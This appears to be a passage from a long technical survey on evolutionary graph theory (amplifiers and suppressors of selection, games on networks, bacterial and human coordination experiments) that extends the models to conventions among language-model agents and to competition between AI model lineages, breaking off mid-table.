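An amplifier of selection is a network that raises ρ for beneficial mutants and lowers it for harmful ones, compared with a well-mixed population of the same size. A suppressor does the opposite. Neither changes the neutral benchmark, because the mutant starts at a random node.

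The simplest amplifier is the star, which has one hub linked to N − 1 leaves. Leaves do almost all the reproducing in a large star, and their offspring always land in the hub. If i of the n leaves are mutants, the hub's current occupant is a mutant with odds of ri to n − i. Leaves change only when the hub reproduces:

- Mutants gain a leaf if the hub holds a mutant (weight ri), reproduces (weight r) and hits a resident leaf (weight n − i).
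- Mutants lose a leaf if the hub holds a resident (weight n − i), reproduces (weight 1) and hits a mutant leaf (weight i).

The ratio of gains to losses is r², because a mutant's descendants have to compete twice, once for the hub and once from it. For large N this gives

ρ ≈ (1 − 1/r²) / (1 − 1/r^(2N))

so an advantage of r = 1.1 acts like one of 1.21, and ρ is about 0.17 instead of 0.09.

The simplest suppressor is a one-way line, in which each individual's offspring replaces the next individual along. Nothing ever replaces the individual at the start, called the root, so its type eventually fills the line. A mutant therefore takes over only if it arises at the root, which has probability 1/N whatever the mutant's fitness. Lieberman and colleagues prove that ρ equals 1/N for every r exactly when a network has a single root.

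For N = 100, the exact values are:

| Network | 10% better | Neutral | 1% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.0058 |
| Star | 0.170 | 0.010 | 0.0032 |
| One-way line | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |

Suppressing selection can be useful. Lieberman and colleagues expect long-lived animals to have tissues in which a few stem cells supply many short-lived cells, because a fast-growing mutant among the short-lived cells then cannot take over.

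### Correcting the superstar

If two rounds of competition turn r into r², more rounds might raise the exponent further. Lieberman and colleagues proposed the superstar, in which many branches surround a root. In each branch, a large reservoir of nodes feeds into a one-way chain of H nodes that leads to the root, and the root sends offspring back to all the reservoirs. They derived ρ ≈ 1 − 1/r^(H+2), so a long enough chain would make any beneficial mutant almost certain to take over.

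The formula was wrong. Díaz and colleagues, in *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars* (2012), proved that for H = 3, ρ cannot exceed

1 − (r + 1)/(2r⁵ + r + 1)

in large superstars. For r = 2 the limit is 0.955, while the original formula gives 0.969. Their simulations on about 40,000 nodes did not show ρ rising with the length of the chain either.

Jamieson-Lane and Hauert (2013), in *Fixation probabilities on superstars, revisited and revised*, found the mistake. The original proof assumed that a mutant in the chain nearly always replaces a resident when it reproduces. In fact it often replaces its own earlier offspring, because mutants move down the chain in unbroken groups. If T is the average length of such a group on arrival, counting lost groups as zero, then in very large superstars

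1 − 1/(r⁴T) ≤ ρ ≤ 1 − 1/(1 + r⁴T)

T grows only about linearly with H. With r = 2 and H = 50, a mutant fails about once in 213 attempts, whereas the original formula implied once in 2⁵².

The main claim still holds, because T has no upper limit and ρ can come arbitrarily close to 1. But when the advantage is small, this requires an enormous population. For r = 1.1, Jamieson-Lane and Hauert's simple lower bound on ρ reaches 0.95 only with a chain of about 1,650 nodes, and both the number of branches and the size of each reservoir must be far larger than that. *Amplifiers for the Moran Process* (2015) proves that the chance of extinction on a superstar of n nodes cannot fall faster than 1/(n log n)^(1/3), so making extinction ten times rarer can take several hundred times as many individuals.

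### Strong amplifiers and their cost in time

A strong amplifier is a family of networks on which ρ approaches 1 for every r above 1 as N grows. *Construction of arbitrarily strong amplifiers of natural selection using evolutionary graph theory* (Pavlogiannis, Tkadlec and colleagues, 2018) shows how to turn almost any connected network into one by choosing how often offspring use each link. The construction uses a small hub and divides the other nodes into short branches that together hold most of the population. Offspring in a branch tend to move towards the hub, so a mutant's descendants invade it repeatedly until they fill it. They then take over the other branches one at a time, while the hub resists invasion by the remaining residents.

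The construction requires unequal weights and self-loops, which let an offspring replace its own parent. Self-loops protect a mutant because offspring from other nodes replace it less often. Without both features, strong amplification is impossible for mutants that arise during reproduction. For mutants that arise at random nodes, it is also impossible if the number of links per node has a fixed limit.

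Amplification also takes time. With r = 1.1 and N = 100, a successful takeover needs about 3,600 generations on a star, compared with 60 in a well-mixed population, because the hub replaces only about one leaf per generation. Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and strong amplifiers of natural selection*, show that the time generally scales as log N generations in well-mixed populations and N log N on stars. They prove that every strong amplifier is slower than a well-mixed population by a factor that grows without limit as N increases. The nodes that protect the first mutant from replacement later protect residents too. But the factor can grow arbitrarily slowly, for example as log log N, if the population consists of a well-mixed hub and isolated leaves with suitable rates of movement between them.

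The delay limits when an amplifier speeds up evolution. If a share μ of births produces new beneficial mutants with r = 1.1, a successful one appears about every 1/(Nμρ) generations. On a star of 100 individuals, this interval exceeds the time to fixation only if μ is below about 1 in 60,000. In a well-mixed population of the same size, the limit is about 1 in 550. At higher mutation rates, successful mutants compete with one another, and the time to fixation matters more than ρ.

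### Why amplification is fragile

**Order of birth and death.** The results above use Birth-death updating, in which a parent reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a neighbour. Under death-Birth updating, a random individual dies first, and its neighbours compete for the vacancy in proportion to fitness. The order makes little difference in large well-mixed populations, but it reverses the result on a star. The hub dies no more often than a leaf, and when it dies, all the leaves compete to fill it. A mutant leaf will therefore probably die before it places an offspring in the hub. Solving the one-step equations for a large star gives ρ ≈ r/N, which is 0.011 for r = 1.1 and N = 100, compared with 0.090 for a well-mixed population under the same rule.

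The star is typical in this respect. In *Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics*, Hindersin and Traulsen (2015) generated random networks with two-way links. Almost all of them amplified selection under Birth-death updating, and almost all suppressed it under death-Birth updating.

Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2020) prove in *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating* that under this rule ρ never exceeds 1 − 1/(r + 1) on any network, so no network can make takeover certain. For example, if everyone has d neighbours, a mutant dies before any of them with probability 1/(d + 1), however fit it is. The paper also proves that any amplification disappears once r exceeds 2N². It describes the best possible ρ as close to the well-mixed value, which is true only for large advantages. At r = 10 the limit is 0.909 against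 0.900, while at r = 1.1 it is 0.524 against 0.091. The theorem therefore allows considerable amplification of small advantages, and some weighted networks called fans do amplify under death-Birth updating when r is below about 1.62.

*Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process with both Birth-death and death-Birth* identifies a class of networks that amplify selection under both rules for r between 1 and 1.2. *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory* (2025) connects the two rules through the rate at which individuals die regardless of their neighbours. As this rate rises, the star changes from an amplifier into a suppressor.

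**Where mutants arise.** If mutations happen during reproduction, most mutants on a star appear in the hub, because nearly all offspring land there, and the next birth usually replaces them. For r = 1.1 and N = 100, ρ is then 0.0036, far below the 0.091 of a well-mixed population. Pavlogiannis and colleagues note that adding weights and self-loops to the star restores ρ ≈ 1 − 1/r² for both sources of mutants.

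**Migration between groups.** In many real populations, each node holds a whole group. *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs* (Abbara, Pagani and colleagues, 2024) models groups that grow, exchange migrants and shrink back to a fixed average size, as bacteria do when a researcher transfers a sample to fresh medium each day. If each leaf sends as many migrants to the hub as it receives, the star behaves like a well-mixed population. With frequent migration, an imbalance in either direction makes the star a suppressor.

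In one example, five groups form a star with a hub and four leaves, and each group averages 100 individuals after every transfer. One group starts with only mutants. Between transfers, mutants increase by a factor of about 1.01 relative to residents. The hub sends ten times as many migrants to each leaf as that leaf sends back. Mutants then take over with probability 0.96 if they start in the hub and 0.23 if they start in a leaf, or 0.38 averaged over the five groups. In a well-mixed population the probability is 0.86. The hub acts much like the root of a one-way line. The star amplifies selection in this model only when migration is rare, the advantage is small and more migrants move into the hub than out of it.

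### Games on networks

In a game, fitness depends on who one's neighbours are, so structure can matter even when all temperatures are equal. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied cooperators who pay a cost to give each neighbour a benefit, and defectors who give nothing. Selection favours cooperation if

benefit/cost > k

where k is the number of neighbours. The rule assumes that everyone has the same k, that N is much larger than k, that selection is weak and that updating is death-Birth.

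*Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* gives a version for any two-strategy game under the same conditions and low mutation. A is more abundant than B if

σa + b > c + σd, with σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1)

In a large well-mixed population, σ is 1 and the condition is risk dominance. A larger σ gives more weight to what players earn against their own type. In the stag hunt, the condition is 5σ > 3 + 3σ, or σ > 1.5, so stag prevails if hunters have fewer than five neighbours.

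On a large circle, one can check this at the border between a block of stag hunters and a block of hare hunters. Each hunter's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from games with its two neighbours.

- If the last stag hunter dies, a stag hunter who earned 10 competes with a hare hunter who earned 6.
- If the first hare hunter dies, a stag hunter who earned 5 competes with a hare hunter who earned 6.

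The totals are 15 for stag and 12 for hare, so under weak selection the border tends to move in stag's favour. Under Birth-death updating, the border moves only when one of the two hunters beside it reproduces. The stag hunter there earns 5 and the hare hunter earns 6, so hare gains ground. Hare also prevails in Ellison's circle, where hunters choose the best reply to their neighbours instead of copying them. Having a network is therefore not enough to favour the efficient convention. The structure of the network matters too, since σ is 1 for a star under death-Birth updating.

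Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, solved the weak-selection problem for every network. Their method traces ancestry backwards, with two lines of descent moving as random walks until they meet. Let t_n be the average time to meet for two walks that start at the ends of a random path of n steps. Cooperation succeeds if

benefit × (t₃ − t₁) > cost × t₂

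The competitors for a vacancy are two steps apart. A cooperator is one step from its own neighbours, who may help it, and three steps from its competitor's neighbours. When t₁ is short, a cooperator's neighbours are likely to share its strategy.

If everyone has k neighbours, the required ratio of benefit to cost is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which approaches k in a large population. For ten players it is 2.67 with two neighbours, 6 with three and 16 with four. With five or more neighbours, no benefit is large enough. σ is 2.2 with two neighbours and 1.4 with three, so among ten hunters, stag prevails on a circle but not when each hunter has three or more neighbours.

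Allen and colleagues find that strong ties between pairs favour cooperation most. According to *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (2019), cooperation on networks with equal temperatures depends on the effective number of neighbours. Someone who has half of all contacts with one partner and divides the rest equally among four others has an effective number of 3.2 instead of 5. These results hold only for weak selection. For arbitrary selection strength, the problem's complexity class makes an efficient general algorithm unlikely.

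### Experiments with bacteria

Chakraborty, Nemzer and Kassen (2023), in *Experimental evidence that network topology can accelerate the spread of beneficial mutations*, compared star networks with well-mixed ones. Each population of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* occupied four wells. In the star, three outer wells exchanged bacteria only with a central well, while in the well-mixed network all four exchanged with one another. The researchers added an antibiotic-resistant mutant to one outer well at a ratio of 1 to 1,000. A low dose of antibiotic gave the mutant an advantage of about 20 per cent. They transferred the bacteria to fresh medium daily, after about 6.7 generations of growth.

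| Migration per transfer | Where the mutant spread faster |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | Well-mixed |
| 1% and 10% | No detectable difference |
| 0.01% and 0.001% | Star, for a short time |

At the two lowest rates, the star's lead disappeared by the fifth or sixth day. In a later run with low migration, mostly towards the hub, and smaller samples at each transfer, the lead lasted about 30 generations. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the mutant first fills its own well, then the hub, and so reaches the other wells in large enough numbers to survive.

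The experiment measured how fast the mutant spread, not how often it took over. When Abbara and colleagues simulated the experiment with about 10,000 initial mutants among 10 million bacteria in the starting well, the mutant took over in every run. Under those conditions, the fixation probability ρ is practically 1 on any connected network, so population structure cannot noticeably change it. Their model did not reproduce the star's faster spread at comparable migration rates, so something outside the model may have caused it.

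In *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Chakraborty, Kassen and Desai (2026) let beneficial mutations arise naturally. They followed 64 four-well populations for about 100 generations, with eight replicates of each combination of two networks, two population sizes and two migration rates. In the star networks, three times as many bacteria moved into the hub as out of it. The smaller populations, which started with about 100,000 bacteria per millilitre, adapted up to 1.5 times as fast on stars as on the other network. The difference was clear for final density (p < 0.01) but borderline for growth rate (p = 0.06). In populations that started 100 times larger, the network had no detectable effect.

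Separate small stars also acquired mutations in the same genes more often than separate small well-mixed populations did. One proposed explanation is that fewer beneficial mutations compete at once in a star, but the difference in the number of mutations was not significant (p = 0.11). The result also fits neither standard theory. In Wright–Fisher models, the network has little effect on fixation and well-mixed populations almost always adapt fastest, while in Moran models, takeovers on a star are much slower than they appeared to be here.

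A direct test of ρ needs conditions in which mutants sometimes fail to take over. Abbara and colleagues propose using their example of five groups of 100. About 16 replicates each of the star and the well-mixed population would be enough to detect the predicted difference, although each replicate could take several hundred transfers, probably done by a robot. This experiment would test suppression, but they advise against testing amplification the same way, because the star amplifies only when most transfers move no cells between groups, and takeover would then take too long.

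## Comparing the predictions with the behaviour of people and language models

Laboratory games can test how people choose and how often they err. But most sessions last between 5 and 200 rounds, which is too short to observe a stationary distribution, so the results still depend heavily on where play starts.

### Effort in large groups and in pairs

A well-known test is *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), a stag hunt with seven levels of effort. In each round, a player earned, in dollars,

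0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

If everyone chooses 7, each earns 1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns 0.70. A player who chooses 7 in a group whose lowest effort is 1 earns only 0.10. Any effort that all players share is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing alone. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives these results:

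| Players | Cost per unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 14 to 16 | 0.10 | 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
| The same groups | None | 96% reached effort 7 by the fifth round |
| The same groups | 0.10 again | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |
| Pairs, new partner each round | 0.10 | No clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner throughout | 0.10 | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |

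Counting mistakes gives a similar contrast between groups and pairs. In a group of 15, if one player lowers their effort by mistake, the best reply for everyone else is to lower theirs too. Moving the group to a higher effort takes 14 mistakes, because raising effort is a player's best reply only if all the others have already raised theirs. In a pair, a move in either direction takes one mistake, so no effort level has an advantage.

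However, the large groups slid because their first choices were widely dispersed and best replies led down from there, not because of rare mistakes. A large group would also have had trouble sustaining high effort. If each of 15 players errs 5 per cent of the time, at least one errs in more than half of all rounds. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, add that all the standard models predict movement towards the lowest effort in this game, so the result cannot show which model people follow.

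The success of fixed pairs is weaker evidence about population models. Crawford suggests that these players, unlike the others, chose partly to influence what their partner would do later. Players whose partners changed are closer to the models, and they did not reliably reach the best equilibrium.

In a related game, groups of nine earned more when their median effort was higher, and each player lost money for being far from the median. Nearly all groups settled within ten rounds on the equilibrium set by their first median. Moving a group to another equilibrium takes at least four mistakes at once, which happens about once in 1,600 rounds at an error rate of 5 per cent. Over ten rounds, the outcome therefore depends on where the group started.

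### Stag hunts between changing partners

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined eight stag-hunt experiments with 970 participants, who could not talk beforehand and did not keep the same partner throughout. Five of the games have the form of the running example, in which hare pays the same whatever the partner does. Rescaling their payoffs so that hare pays 3 and a lone stag hunter earns nothing gives:

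| Payoff for catching a stag | Barrier for stag | Participants | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.33 | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 90 | 69% | 90% |
| 4.36 | 0.69 | 90 | 73% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 110 | 60% | 56% |
| 3.75 | 0.80 | 80 | 41% | 13% |

In four of the five games, stag hunting became more common if it started above the barrier and less common if it started below. In the exception, the barrier was 0.69 and stag hunting started only slightly above it. The replicator equation therefore predicts the direction of change over a few rounds quite well.

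The running example, with a payoff of 5 and a barrier of 0.6, falls between the second and third games. In both, about 70 per cent of people hunted stag in the first round. If the same share did so in the running example, the population would start above the barrier, and stag hunting would probably spread at first. But hare is risk-dominant and prevails in the long run under most of the rules considered earlier.

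Dal Bó and colleagues find that stag is more common when it is risk-dominant, but that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to choose it. Lowering the barrier makes stag more common gradually, with no jump at one half. In their own experiment, participants played sixteen stag hunts at once, and fewer chose stag at intermediate barriers than in the earlier studies. A payment method designed to make people risk-neutral did not change their choices.

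### Raising the cost of a wrong choice

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) kept stag's barrier at 0.8 and varied how much a player loses by choosing the worse reply. Each session had eight players and 75 rounds. The table below uses a scale on which stag pays 45 against stag and nothing against hare. Dal Bó and colleagues' data give these shares of stag hunters:

| Hare's payoff against stag / hare | Relative size of payoff differences | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 | Range across sessions in round 8 |
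|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 / 12 | 1 | 75% | 71% | 38–100% |
| 40 / 20 | 1.7 | 70% | 55% | 13–88% |
| 35 / 40 | 3.3 | 53% | 31% | 0–75% |

The first row also includes 64 participants from a later experiment with an equivalent game.

Error counting predicts that hare will win in the long run in all three games, because the barrier is the same in each. Under the Fermi rule, larger payoff differences act like a higher β, so players should move towards hare more reliably. The results fit this prediction, but the games already differed in the first round, before anyone could learn from experience.

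One reason may be that hare also became safer. Its two possible payoffs were 30 apart in the first game and 5 apart in the third. The experiment in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separated the effects of payoff differences and relative riskiness. With relative riskiness constant, larger payoff differences did not change how often people chose each strategy, although they made people choose the best reply more often and respond more to past play. Changing relative riskiness with payoff differences constant had a sharp effect. The Fermi rule does not capture this effect because it uses only payoff differences.

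The wide ranges across sessions show how much history matters. In the third game, a group of eight could all be hunting hare by round 8, or six of them could still be hunting stag. To predict the next few rounds, an analyst needs the current share of stag hunters as well as the payoffs.

### What people's errors look like

Blume asked how noise affects which convention prevails. In *What noise matters?*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Nax (2021) made this an empirical question about which kinds of errors people make.

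Lim and Neary ran an experiment with twelve groups of 20 people, who each chose one of two actions in each of 200 rounds. Players earned money for every other player in their group who chose the same action, but each group contained two subgroups that preferred different actions. In the first game, members of the larger subgroup earned 0.57 for each match on their preferred action and 0.43 on the other, before averaging over the 19 other players.

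| Subgroup sizes | Payoff per match on own favourite | Choices that were not best replies | Where play converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 9 | 0.57 and 0.67 | 10.8% | Smaller subgroup's favourite |
| 12 and 8 | 0.58 and 0.71 | 5.7% | Larger subgroup's favourite |
| 15 and 5 | 0.58 and 0.80 | 6.4% | Larger subgroup's favourite |

Over 92 per cent of all choices were best replies to the previous round. The remaining choices moved every group between basins of attraction, between 5 and 27 times per session. A model with a constant error rate predicts the final convention in all three games, while a model with logit errors predicts it in only two.

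Error rates varied, though. People turned down the best reply in 1 to 9 per cent of cases when it was their own favourite, but in most comparisons they did so in 13 to 35 per cent of cases when it was the other subgroup's favourite. Errors also became less common over the 200 rounds.

A player's own last move was the clearest predictor of an error. People erred about half of the time in the round after an error, compared with 3 to 4 per cent after a best reply. Some participants said afterwards that they had deviated to signal unhappiness with the current convention. However, the regression does not separate the effect of a previous error from stable differences between people, which could explain part of the pattern.

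Lim and Neary find that errors were rarer when the best reply had a higher payoff, but did not depend on the alternative's payoff. This suggests that errors depend more on dissatisfaction than on the payoff they sacrifice, which would favour stag in the stag hunt used as the running example. But the relationship with the best reply's payoff comes mainly from the third game, and the pooled results for the other two show no significant effect.

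By contrast, Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, found that people made errors less often when an error meant a larger loss of payoff. In their experiment on networks, 96 per cent of decisions were best replies. Error rates also varied with the payoffs people had already received, in a way that suggests trial and error. Some people made errors more often than others, but there was little sign that errors clustered in time.

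The two studies presented payoffs differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. Mäs and Nax showed what each action would earn for every possible number of others choosing it, so participants could see how much they would lose by making an error. Lim and Neary showed only the payoffs for individual meetings, and participants had to work out the totals, usually within ten seconds. On the other hand, the effect of the size of the loss is harder to measure in half of Mäs and Nax's treatments, which had only six payoff levels, than in Lim and Neary's games, which had 80.

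Some errors may be unintentional. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* attributes about half of the noise in its experiment to small errors in judging what the options are worth.

Both 2016 experiments link errors to a player's own experience, but their results differ on whether the error rate depends on how much payoff the player loses by making the error. An analyst who assumes either a constant error rate or logit errors should check whether the prediction also holds under the other assumption.

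### Are people's mutations rare?

Error rates of 4 to 8 per cent are high for methods that assume rare mutation. If 20 people erred independently, only about 44 per cent of rounds would be free of errors at the lower rate and 19 per cent at the higher one. More rounds would be error-free if the same few people made most of the errors. Even then, the population would often be mixed, whereas these methods treat it as almost always uniform.

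An error in these experiments differs slightly from a mutation in a model of copying. Copying someone who earns less also counts as an error if it is not the best reply, but the Fermi rule allows for such copying without a mutation. Lim and Neary's participants saw only their own payoff and the number of people choosing each action. They could not copy high earners, so their choices cannot be used to estimate β for the Fermi rule.

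In 2010, Traulsen and colleagues ran an experiment that placed people on a virtual grid and measured how they changed strategy. People changed strategy spontaneously more often than many models assume. For human groups, it is therefore safer to calculate the full stationary distribution at a measured exploration rate than to start from the rare-mutation limit.

### Conventions among language models

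Populations of language models can also settle on conventions. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes a naming game played by 24 copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Their scores rose if the letters matched and fell otherwise. Each agent's prompt contained its last five interactions but did not mention a wider population.

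The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. Populations of agents running each model reached a shared convention, and all except those running Llama 2, the oldest model, did so within about 15 rounds. Each agent interacted a few times per round. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The payoffs were the same for every letter, so each should have had an equal chance of winning, but some letters won far more often. Bias in individual agents could not fully explain this. With ten letters, Claude and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference in their first choice, yet their populations favoured particular letters. Populations of initially unbiased agents also favoured one letter when there were only two, because the models responded differently to different histories of letters, successes and failures.

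Ashery and colleagues also had small groups of agents in the population always use a new name, and found that such committed minorities can change an established convention.

### How group size changes the winning word

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the population size, N, in a naming game with two words. They tested eleven pairs of words with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, whichever words they used, so the payoffs put the barrier at one half and favour neither word at any population size.

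To study large populations, Flint and colleagues first measured how each model responds to every possible memory:

1. An interaction has four possible outcomes, since the agent and its partner each choose one of two words. With zero to five interactions in memory, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories.
2. For each memory, they recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the two words.
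3. In the simulation, agents drew words from this table of probabilities and then updated their memories, so the researchers did not have to run the language model at every step.

Simulations from these tables closely matched populations in which the language models themselves chose the words.

With 24 agents, interaction could strengthen an individual preference, reverse it, or create a preference among neutral agents. The direction also depended on the model. Individual agents had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his" in all four models, but Qwen and Phi populations favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations favoured "his". The standard naming game with a fixed individual bias produces only the strengthening effect.

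Larger populations were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", individual agents were neutral but populations favoured "African". A simple calculation gives similar results. Suppose each agent's first choice is a coin toss, and "African" wins if more than 40 per cent of the first choices favour it. Approximating the random variation in these choices with a normal distribution gives:

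| N | Share of runs won by "African" | Simple calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 40 per cent barrier is chosen to fit the data, and chance continues to affect the agents after their first choice. But the calculation shows how a small asymmetry can have little effect among three agents and yet decide every run among 1,000, because random variation in the starting share shrinks as 1/√N while the distance to the barrier stays the same.

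The population size at which chance stops mattering varied widely across word pairs and models. With "short" and "tall", the same word won every time in populations of just two Llama agents. With "Black" and "White", chance still affected Qwen populations of around 10,000. The simple calculation would give a similar result with a barrier of 48.5 per cent, as the weaker word would still win about one run in 740 at that size.

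Population size could also change which word was favoured. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Testing one agent or a pair would therefore have wrongly predicted which word a larger group favoured.

### The infinite-population prediction for language models

Flint and colleagues explain the behaviour of large populations with a mean-field equation, which ignores chance, as the replicator equation does. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k. Then

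dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term removes agents whose memory changes, and the double sum adds those who arrive at memory k. Interactions that leave a memory at k contribute equally to both terms and cancel.

In most cases, the only resting points are the two states in which every memory contains just one word. The researchers tested whether small disturbances to each state grow or shrink. For some combinations of model and words, only the favoured word's state is stable. For others, both are stable, but agents with empty memories start in the favoured word's basin of attraction. A large population then settles on that word every time, although the other word would also last once established.

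The starting point and the basins of attraction determine the outcome in these simulations, unlike in stochastic stability. The simulations stop at consensus, so they do not show how long a convention would survive occasional errors.

The equation also identifies "less" and "more" as an exception. Both uniform states are unstable for these words in Llama populations, so large populations remain mixed. Large Llama populations also often fail to agree on "old" or "young". Adding agents therefore makes the winning word more predictable where consensus is possible, but does not guarantee consensus.

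The main size effects persisted when Flint and colleagues changed the memory length, the rewards or the randomness of the models' output. They also appeared when agents could give short reasons for their choices, although reversals of individual preferences need more testing in that setting.

In these experiments, all agents in a population were copies of one model, any two could meet, and they chose between only two words. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their preferences may change with the task or the wording of the prompt. The population sizes at which outcomes became predictable may therefore differ for newer models or mixed populations. The agents also adjusted their choices without copying more successful agents or replacing one another, so the experiments do not measure fixation probabilities for competing models.

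## Applying the models to AI systems

Language models spread by copying, and one family of models can displace another. The fixation formulas depend on the population size N, which is ambiguous for AI systems. A company may run a million copies of one model, but only a few companies build leading models, so N could be in the millions or below ten, depending on whether it counts copies or companies.

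### What counts as one individual

N should count the units that change type independently. If users switch between models one at a time, each user is an individual. If a company replaces a version everywhere at once, all its copies change together, so the individual is the whole lineage, meaning a model and everything copied or derived from it.

Suppose six lineages share a market equally, and one of them is 1 per cent worse or better than the other five. With constant fitness, the Moran process gives these chances that it takes over:

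| Quality of the lineage | 6 lineages, each replaced as a whole | 600 companies, each choosing for all its staff | A million users, each choosing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% worse | 0.163 | 0.004 | Below 10⁻³⁶⁰⁰ |
| Equal | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 1% better | 0.171 | 0.63 | Almost 1 |

Among six lineages, the worse one is almost as likely to take over as a neutral one. Even a lineage that is 20 per cent worse takes over with probability 0.089, more than half the neutral value. Among a million independent users, the worse one practically never takes over, and its chance is smaller still if it starts with a single user. The example is not a forecast, since real lineages do not leave a market at random, but it shows how much the result depends on whether the model treats lineages or users as the individuals.

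The middle column is probably closer to the way many organisations buy software. One department chooses for thousands of people, so N is the number of departments.

The supply of new variants needs to be counted separately from the number of copies. In a biological population, more individuals produce more mutants, but copying a file of model weights, the numbers that define a trained model, is exact. Hintze (2026) therefore argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that spreads only in this way does not evolve. To get heritable variation, Hintze had small language models write out a "genome", a program of 1,791 bytes that trains the next model. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring genomes were exact copies, and all the others had errors that broke the program. After Hintze added comments that the computer copies but never runs, an error in a comment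 passed to all 20 children of the model that carried it.

In ordinary deployment, new variants appear when a developer trains, fine-tunes or merges models, and running another million copies adds none. The waiting-time formula 1/(Nμρ) is therefore wrong if N is the number of copies, because Nμ must be the rate at which developers produce new variants.

### When identical copies fail or change together

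Copies of the same model share its flaws. Suppose a lineage has a million copies, and each has a 1 per cent chance per month of a fault that forces its operator to withdraw it. On average, operators then withdraw 10,000 copies a month. If the faults are independent, the standard deviation is about 100 copies, and the lineage's share hardly fluctuates. If the fault lies in the weights and affects every copy at once, the standard deviation is about 100,000. Adding copies does not average out this variation, because operators withdraw either no copies or all of them in a given month.

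Wholesale replacement is an extreme case of the skewed reproduction described earlier, because one file leaves a million copies and the others leave none. Suppose that a million users normally switch one at a time, but occasionally one copy, picked at random, becomes the version that everyone uses. Let a generation be the time in which each user reconsiders once on average. A lineage that is 1 per cent worse and starts with a sixth of the users then has these chances of taking over:

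| Average time between wholesale replacements | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| 10 generations | 0.154 |
| 100 generations | 0.088 |
| 1,000 generations | 0.017 |
| No replacements | Practically zero |

As in Der's model, the lineage's chance at the first replacement equals its share at that time. A worse lineage therefore does best when replacements are frequent, because its share has had less time to shrink.

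Choosing the replacement at random is the worst case. If the people choosing it test the candidates and can detect a difference of 1 per cent, the replacement is very strong selection. If their tests are too noisy to detect that difference, the choice is close to drift, even though they are trying to pick the best model.

### How many lineages there are

Most public data concern open models, whose weights anyone can download, and the main platform for these is Hugging Face. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and traced their family trees. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models in up to five generations. Only two of Granite's 18 direct descendants have descendants of their own. Merging complicates such trees because a merged model has several parents.

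The number of files on the platform is therefore a poor guide to the number of lineages. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) states that the 200 most downloaded models, 0.01 per cent of the total, account for 49.6 per cent of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025), a study the report draws on, gives the same share for the 2,875 models that were among the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks. If the report took its figure from this study, it overstated the concentration. The concentration is still high. By August 2026, 1.5 per cent of the platform's 2.96 million model repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

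The family of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen has grown especially fast. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 of them in March 2026. In August it counted 151,448, against 82,506 for Google's models, in a report that Constellation Research quotes. At the end of November, when Hugging Face published its fall report, the figure was above 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary. Alibaba's own figure was already over 300,000 in August, as Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. The count depends on which models are included. Hugging Face's March figure rises above 200,000 if it includes every model tagged with the name Qwen.

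If p is a lineage's share, the chance that two random picks belong to the same lineage is Σp², summed over all lineages. The effective number of lineages, 1/Σp², is the number of equally common lineages that would give the same chance. Economists call Σp² the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure market concentration.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, track about 1,500 of the main open language models. Their shares give:

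| Measure | Two largest shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
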